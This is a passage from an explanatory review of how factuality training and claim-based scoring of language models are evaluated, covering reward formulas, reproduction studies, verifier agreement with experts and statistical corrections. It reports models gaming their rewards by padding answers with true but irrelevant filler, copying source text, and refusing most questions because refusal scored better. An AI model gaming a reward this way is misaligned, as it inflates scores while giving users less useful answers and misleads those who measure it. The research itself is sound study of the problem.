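The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer on topic. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights on these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

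| Terms in the reward | Precision, % | Supported claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It had raised its precision by adding general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for both precision and the judge's score as their main model, and it gained 23.1 points of precision and made 23% more supported claims. Its win rate is weaker evidence of its quality, because the judge's score measures nearly the same thing.

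Adding true but irrelevant claims raises an answer's first term, S ÷ (1 + T). Suppose an answer makes three claims and the evidence supports two of them. Its first term is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. Adding ten true statements about something else raises the term to 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86, because precision rises from 67% to 92% and the extra 1 in the denominator matters less. Even when precision stays the same, the term rises with the number of claims. One supported claim out of one earns 0.50, and nineteen out of nineteen earn 0.95.

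Other developers have tried different corrections. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question so that training can reward recall. It also penalises excessive length. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) gives its medical model less credit for redundant claims and adjusts the strength of the factuality penalty according to how well the model does the medical task.

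### Copying from the source

A model that answers from supplied passages can raise its score more easily by copying them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to increase the share of their sentences that the passages support. Before this training, the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

The table shows that model's results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures whether the answer contains the expected facts.

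| Training | Supported sentences, % | Text copied, % | Words per answer | Empty sentences, % | Refusals, % | Exact match, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for changing too much | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

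All three kinds of training raised the score and made the answers less useful. Training on the support reward alone produced 14-word answers that were mostly copied. Penalising copying made the model refuse most questions and fill its answers with empty sentences.

Pham and colleagues address this by crediting a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Their method also compares each sentence with the others written for the same question. In ordinary training, every sentence in an answer gets the same credit, so a copied sentence benefits from the good ones around it. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the new method cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. Two language models compared whole answers and rated the new ones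 about equal to the original model's.

### Five training methods, rebuilt

Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether published gains from factuality training hold up. They rebuilt five methods, first in conditions as close as possible to those in the original papers and then on one shared model and benchmark. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO.

| Method | What the training favours | Result in the original setup |
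|---|---|---|
| FLAME (2024) | Answers with a higher supported-claim percentage | Factuality improved, but the helpfulness win rate was 37.7%, against a published 51.2% |
| FactAlign (2024) | Answers with a high F1@100, and supported sentences | The released model gained 2.7 points; a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL (2026) | Correct short answers, and refusals over wrong answers | The published gain appeared, along with far more refusals |
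| FactGRPO (2025) | Precision, with optional terms for detail and relevance | Biography precision rose by 1.1 points, against a published 21.2 |
| FAITH (2026) | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Precision rose by 0.3 points, against a published 1.2 |

None of the published results was fully reproduced. KnowRL's result shows how a score can rise while a model gets worse. Its released model raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that figure counts only the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10% to 93% of the 500 questions, and correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward encourages this because it gives 1 point for a refusal, 2 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Refusing therefore scores higher on average unless the model has at least a two-thirds chance of being right.

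For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and scored long answers with VeriScore. Alpaca-Fact is a set of 253 everyday requests for facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The relevance filter uses a language model to remove claims that don't address the prompt.

| Model | Biographies, precision %, before / after filter | Biographies, F1@20 after filter | Alpaca-Fact, precision %, before / after filter | TruthfulQA, accuracy % |
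|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1 / 28.3 | 0.325 | 61.8 / 49.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 33.8 / 29.4 | 0.324 | 62.1 / 50.0 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 / 28.4 | 0.326 | 59.8 / 48.4 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 / 23.7 | 0.291 | 58.2 / 47.1 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 / 30.1 | 0.342 | 62.4 / 47.1 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 / 37.2 | 0.036 | 10.1 / 9.7 | 17.0 |

No method was clearly better than the base model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and neither is strong evidence of a better model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were about three words long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 was 0.017 above the base model's, but this gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23, the median after they added another set of FactGRPO answers.

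The type of training made little difference. Each method except FactAlign first fine-tunes the model on example answers, and this stage set the length and format of the model's output. The later stage, which rewards factuality, changed long-form precision by less than three points.

### True but irrelevant

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for true claims that don't address the prompt. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model generated a disclaimer that it had no information about him, followed by an explanation that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. Another answer, which was about the Shaolin Temple instead of the humorist Shaolin, scored 0.84.

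These answers come from a first run that left out the judge term, but a second run with the full reward behaved similarly. The judge's preference counts for only 0.1 in the full reward, so a model can easily gain more than that by adding filler.

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote at length. The base model lost 7 and 13 points, so the filler was there before the factuality training. The training rewards gave no incentive to remove it.

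VeriScore also counted text that hardly makes a claim, such as bare song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, which it marked as supported. It gave credit each time a claim was repeated.

### How much the measurement changes the result

Evaluation choices changed the scores more than training did. Apart from K, the source used to check claims had the largest effect. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web search supported. Switching from web search to Wikipedia moved FLAME and FactGRPO from slightly below the base model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

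VeriScore often extracts a different list of claims when it is run again on the same answer, which adds noise to its scores. Amatya and colleagues found a similar problem with the SAFE scores that FactAlign uses. When they scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the averages differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for the released FactAlign model. They then scored both models in the same session on 190 prompts and found nearly the same gain, with a much smaller margin of error.

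The treatment of empty answers also affects the score. An answer with no claims counts as zero precision, and leaving such answers out would raise FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10% to 78%.

To check the verdicts, two team members each labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed on 203 of the claims they both judged for web support, and VeriScore matched 84% of those labels (kappa 0.65). The annotators agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so its scores are probably too low. If those rates held for the base model's biographies, the true share of supported claims would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed.

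The relevance filter had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore an upper limit on the effect of filler.

The study is evidence that the published gains are fragile, but weaker evidence that factuality training can't work. Amatya and colleagues trained one small model once with each method, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They had to make substitutions because code and data were missing, and only one of the five original teams had replied to their questions. The limited training matters most for FactGRPO, which got 400 steps, about a ninth of the original number. Chen and colleagues' 23-point gain may still appear with full training.

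## 2023 to 2026: how far the scores agree with expert annotators

The researchers who write a paper often grade the scorer's verdicts themselves. VeriFastScore's first author checked its output, and two members of Amatya's team labelled the claims in their audit. Authors know the labelling rules well, but they also hope for a particular result. Crowd workers have no stake in the result and cost less, but Thomson and Reiter found that many can't do the work. Domain experts can judge things that lay readers can't, such as whether a paper supports a statement about tumour genetics, but they are expensive, so most expert studies cover only a few hundred claims.

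*ExpertQA*, from 2023, was an early exception. It recruited 484 experts in 32 fields, collected 2,177 questions from them, and had the same experts judge the answers claim by claim. Someone who asks a question from their own field knows what a good answer looks like, but most of the labels reflect only the asker's judgement.

No verifier in the MiniCheck comparison scored above 60% on these answers. Only one expert annotated each answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from verifier errors and how much from claims on which a second expert would have disagreed with the first.

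### News claims checked on the open web

For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) collected labels from at least two experts per claim. The benchmark comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI answers about news and politics. The benchmark has about 3,100 prompts and scores each answer on its sources, neutrality and factuality.

For factuality, a model first lists every claim in the answer that might be verifiable. Four filters then remove claims that don't stand alone, are too vague to check, combine several assertions, or change the answer's meaning. Specialists with fact-checking experience label the remaining claims true or false. They see the prompt, the full answer and the date it was generated, and they look for evidence themselves.

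NewsBench's specialists mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, so ambiguous and disputed claims count as true. This is close to the reverse of FActScore's rule, under which a claim fails unless the source supports it. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 claims, search results supported 55% and contradicted 2.8%, so the sample would score 55% under FActScore's rule and 97% under NewsBench's.

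The test set had about 300 claims, sampled so that a fifth were unsupported. The specialists' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.51. Even the top of that interval is below the usual minimum of 0.667. Experts in the same project agreed much better on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) and on what type of source it cited (0.83).

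Experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Wilde and colleagues asked them to record their reasoning and found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two people can read the same government statements and still differ on whether they show this of "most states". For neutrality, the experts had a flowchart with separate rules for each type of question, which probably left less to individual judgement.

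A senior expert settled the disagreements, and Wilde and colleagues compared the automated judge with the settled labels. The judge is an agent that uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web. Its macro-F1 was 0.69 and its raw agreement was 74%. The published averages imply that it accepted about 73% of the claims the experts considered true and about 23% of those they considered false. That gives a kappa of about 0.4, so the judge agreed with the settled labels roughly as well as the specialists agreed with each other.

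Forum AI's launch announcement, *Introducing NewsBench*, advertises 86% agreement with the expert consensus. The paper reports about that level of agreement for neutrality, but well below it for factuality.

In most of its disagreements with the experts, the judge called a claim false that they had called true. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these claims and found that the judge was right or had a reasonable case in 60% of them. In one case, an answer had stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. However, the review covered only claims that the judge had rejected, so it could only improve the judge's record and could not reveal false claims that the judge had accepted.

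The judge then scored about 12,500 answers from four models:

| Model | Claims per answer | Claims judged false, % | Answers with a false claim, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07 | 24.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30 | 41.1 |

These rates don't fit the test results. A judge that rejects 27% of true claims should have marked more than a quarter of all claims false, but in the full run it marked fewer than 5% false for every model. The test claims must have been much harder than typical ones, or the judge must have worked differently in the full run.

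The judge's error rate on ordinary claims is therefore unknown, and even a low rate would affect the last column. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, it would mark at least one claim false in about 16% of fully correct answers with 17 claims each. The judge also runs partly on GPT-5.5, the model with the best result, and Wilde and colleagues don't break down the judge's accuracy by model.

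### Two studies with much higher agreement

In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write clinical guidelines, with references, for 50 types of tumour. GPT-4.1 then read the cited sources and decided whether they supported each claim. To test its decisions, three senior medical experts each labelled the same 200 pairs of claim and reference. Measured against the experts' majority labels, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 86.4% and a kappa of 0.79.

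Those figures imply that GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority on about 90% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with one another. They also describe the task inconsistently. In the main text, GPT-4.1 judges whether the claim and the source are about the same specific topic, which is a much weaker test than whether the source supports the claim. The prompt in the appendix requires evidence for the specific assertion and doesn't accept overlap in topic alone. The experts applied the stricter standard, and the high agreement suggests that GPT-4.1 did too.

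*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 on 300 claims, but this doesn't measure agreement between a verifier and experts. Peerify checks what reviewers wrote about papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. For example, a reviewer's claim that a method beat every rival is "partially supported" if the paper shows that it beat most of them. The other labels are "supported", "not supported" and "not determined".

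The labels behind the 0.87 came from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the discussion between authors and reviewers and judged whether the authors had conceded or disputed each point. The two models disagreed on 40% of the 800 claims, and a person chose the label for those. Two annotators with training in computer science then labelled 300 of the claims by hand. They agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.96) and matched the existing labels on 90.3%. A person had already chosen the label for many of these claims, so the 90.3% partly measures agreement between people. According to a table caption, the labels came from models that had read the manuscript, but the counts fit only the labels based on the discussions.

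Models that had to check the same 300 claims against the manuscript did far worse. The best labelled 37.7% of them correctly. The annotators had labelled 107 of the 300 "partially supported", so a program that always gave that label would have scored 35.7%.

The approximate figures in this table are calculated from published averages.

| What was compared with human labels | Annotators | Evidence for the automatic label | Raw agreement, % | Kappa |
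|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench's judge | Fact-checking specialists | Open web | 74 | about 0.4 |
| MedProbeBench's judge | Three senior medical experts | Cited source | about 90 | 0.79 |
| Peerify's labels, partly chosen by a person | Two people trained in computer science | Authors' discussion with reviewers | 90.3 | 0.87 |
| Peerify's best verifier | The same two people | Manuscript | 37.7 | – |

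### Why the figures differ so much

Expertise doesn't explain the differences in annotator agreement. Agreement was low among NewsBench's specialists and among the vets in the VetScore study, but almost perfect among Peerify's graduate-level researchers.

Supplying the source makes the task easier because nobody has to find the evidence, which probably helps explain why MedProbeBench's figures are higher than NewsBench's. But it doesn't guarantee agreement. The vets also worked from supplied excerpts, and their alpha on whether the excerpts supported a claim was 0.62. Peerify's verifiers had the whole manuscript and still did little better than giving the same answer every time.

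Label balance explains only a small part of the gap between NewsBench's kappa of about 0.4 and MedProbeBench's 0.79. Kappa tends to be lower when one label dominates, and about four fifths of NewsBench's test claims were supported. MedProbeBench's published figures imply a more even split, with the rarer label on about 36% of the pairs. With that split and the same error rates, NewsBench's judge would have a kappa of about 0.47.

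A scorer's results also depend heavily on how strictly it treats partial support. In Peerify, 20 of the 29 mismatches between the human labels and the existing ones were between "partially supported" and a neighbouring label, and only three were between "supported" and "not supported". If a scorer has only two verdicts, 61% of the 300 claims pass when partially supported claims count as supported, and 26% pass when they don't.

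Verifiers can also be too strict and reject correct claims. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested their verifiers on 500 claims taken from the manuscripts themselves, all of which should pass, and examined 150 of the wrong verdicts. In 55% of them, the verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim over a small detail, such as an exact count missing from the passage. In 36%, the search had missed the passage. The remaining errors were malformed outputs.

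Agreement is also higher when the verifier and the annotators use the same evidence. GPT-4.1 and the medical experts judged each claim against the same reference, while NewsBench's specialists searched separately and may have found different pages. Peerify has the clearest evidence of this effect. The same two models, with a person settling disagreements, labelled all 800 claims twice, first from the discussions and then from the manuscripts. The two sets of labels matched on 175 claims, or 22%. Given how often each label occurs, chance would produce about 163 matches, so the kappa is only 0.02.

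The question changed along with the evidence, since authors may concede a point that their manuscript doesn't settle. Even so, a kappa of 0.87 with one set of evidence doesn't predict the kappa with another. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 matching claims as a high-confidence subset, which is hard to justify because chance would produce nearly as many matches.

Some apparent verifier errors will also be mistakes in the human labels, as Seo and colleagues found in older benchmarks.

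### Answers damaged on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deliberately adding errors to correct answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues did this at EURECOM, a French research institute, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* (2025). They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer and then wrote four versions with progressively more errors, making 500 texts in total.

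One answer described the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776. The first damaged version changed the date to 5 August 1776, and the second changed the year to 1781. In the last version, the colonies had broken free of Spanish rule.

A good scorer should give each version a lower score than the one before. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, and −1 here would mean the score fell at every step. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the decline follows a straight line. The claim-based methods split the answer and the original into claims, then compare the claims using either a language model or a separate entailment model. The direct judges are six open models that each scored the whole answer.

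| Method | Kendall's tau | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, compared by GPT-4o mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claims, compared by an entailment model | −0.94 to −0.96 | −0.82 to −0.83 |
| Direct judges | −0.70 to −0.86 | −0.62 to −0.74 |

Scores from the claim-based methods tracked how damaged each answer was more closely than those from any direct judge. With GPT-4o mini, the average score fell from about 1 for the paraphrase to about 0.2 for the most damaged version. Model size made little difference to the claim-based methods, which suggests that splitting the answer into claims mattered more.

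The test is easier than real scoring, though. The scorer is given the correct answer, so it never has to search, and most of the errors are altered dates, names, quantities and descriptions, which a claim-by-claim comparison is well suited to finding. The amount of damage is also only roughly known. Gharsallah and colleagues found that some edits left an answer's main point intact and others made the answer contradict itself.

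Two evaluators also compared the model's damaged versions with an expert's for 20 questions, without knowing which was which. They mostly rated the two versions equally good. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.11, although they rarely preferred opposite versions.

### Graders in system cards

AI companies publish claim-based error rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and the graders that produce these rates need the same kind of validation. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people check claims extracted by its grader, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

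The human annotators may well have missed errors, since a model with web search can check more pages than a person has time for. But if they did, their labels can't show how accurate the grader is, and the conclusion depends on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed claims. The 75% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false.

The disagreement is large compared with the error rates that the grader measures. These are the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card:

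| Model | Incorrect claims, % | Answers with a major incorrect claim, % | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

People and the grader disagreed about a quarter of the claims they both judged, which is nearly twice the highest error rate in the chart and more than five times the lowest. The order of the models could still be right if the grader makes similar mistakes on all of them. The difference between o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 is large, and the last column shows that the lower error rate didn't come from saying much less. The absolute percentages are much less certain.

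### Assessments by professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers can also judge answers without an automatic scorer. In February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about claims they were preparing to debunk. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Some models gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article, while others repeated the error.

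We can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors because Full Fact didn't report how many answers it checked. The questions were also unusually hard, since each concerned a recent false claim and many were about images. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

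A later, more systematic project, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, sets out five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the team put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and hand-annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

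Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But a supported-claim percentage can easily miss the faults that recurred. Some answers gave an old policy or figure as current, which an old web page would support. Others described a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. If the answer leaves out the restriction, a search may return an official page for England and the claim will pass. A few chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next, which a scorer can't detect from a single answer.

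### Correcting the percentage

If researchers know how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its average. Suppose that it accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. For a model whose true rate is 90%, it reports

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.885, or 88.5%

For a model whose true rate is 50%, it reports

0.95 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.625, or 62.5%

A true difference of 40 points shrinks to 26, and the two kinds of mistake cancel out, as they sometimes did for FActScore, only when the true rate is about 86%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

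true rate = (reported rate − 0.30) ÷ 0.65

The 0.65 is the difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.95 − 0.30. A reported 62.5% becomes 0.325 ÷ 0.65, or 50%. The closer the two rates are, the more the correction magnifies any error in the inputs, because the divisor is smaller. If a verifier accepts both kinds of claim equally often, the formula would divide by zero, and the verifier's results give no information about the true rate.

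The acceptance rates have to be measured on similar text, because they depend on how hard the claims are to check. Suppose that on a new subject the verifier accepts only 10% of unsupported claims instead of 30%. If 50% of the claims are supported, the uncorrected score is 52.5%, but correcting it with the old rates lowers it to 35%.

NewsBench is a more extreme case. Its test results imply that the judge accepts about 73% of supported claims and 23% of unsupported ones. In the full run, it accepted 95.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims, which gives a corrected rate of (0.957 − 0.23) ÷ 0.50, or 145%, an impossible result. A possible reason is that Wilde and colleagues took the unsupported claims they added to the test set from claims that an earlier version of the judge had rejected. The set would then contain far more wrongly rejected claims than ordinary answers do.

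The safest approach is to have experts label a random sample of the claims being scored. Suppose a verifier checks 2,000 claims and accepts 75.5% of them. Experts label another 200 claims from the same answers and find 140 supported and 60 unsupported. The verifier accepts 133 of the 140 (95%) and 18 of the 60 (30%), the same rates as before. The corrected estimate of the share of claims that are supported is therefore (0.755 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 70%.

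The two acceptance rates are themselves estimates, and the second comes from only 60 claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore includes the uncertainty from both the scored claims and the labelled sample in its confidence intervals. For this example, the usual approximation is:

variance = [r(1 − r) ÷ 2,000 + t² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 140 + (1 − t)² × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 60] ÷ 0.65²

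Here r is the reported rate (0.755) and t is the corrected rate (0.70). The square root of the variance is 0.037, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives an interval of about 7 points on either side of 70%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 unsupported claims, so labelling more unsupported claims would narrow the interval fastest.

When the labelled sample is random, there is a simpler method that also gives a narrower interval. The verifier accepted 151 of the 200 sampled claims and the experts 140, so its average on the sample was 5.5 points too high. Subtracting 5.5 from 75.5% again gives 70%. The table compares the options:

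| Estimate | Supported claims, % | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone, 2,000 claims | 75.5 | 73.6–77.4 |
| Experts alone, 200 claims | 70.0 | 63.6–76.4 |
| Corrected with the two acceptance rates | 70.0 | 62.8–77.2 |
| Corrected by subtracting the average difference | 70.0 | 64.8–75.2 |

Using the verifier alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain 70% because it ignores the verifier's bias. Correcting with the acceptance rates is slightly less precise than using the experts' labels alone, but it is more useful when the sample deliberately includes extra unsupported claims, because the simple average difference would then be wrong. Amatya and colleagues' audit, which moved one estimate from 35% to about 57%, was a rough correction of this general kind.

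All four intervals treat the claims as independent, but claims from the same answer often share a subject and a search result, so the verifier tends to get several of them wrong together. Sampling whole answers and calculating the interval from the variation between answers avoids overstating the result's precision.

The intervals also assume that the experts' labels are correct. If another panel would use a different standard for what counts as true, as NewsBench's specialists did, labelling more claims with the same panel won't remove that uncertainty. Having two panels label the same sample would at least show how much the corrected percentage depends on the choice of experts.
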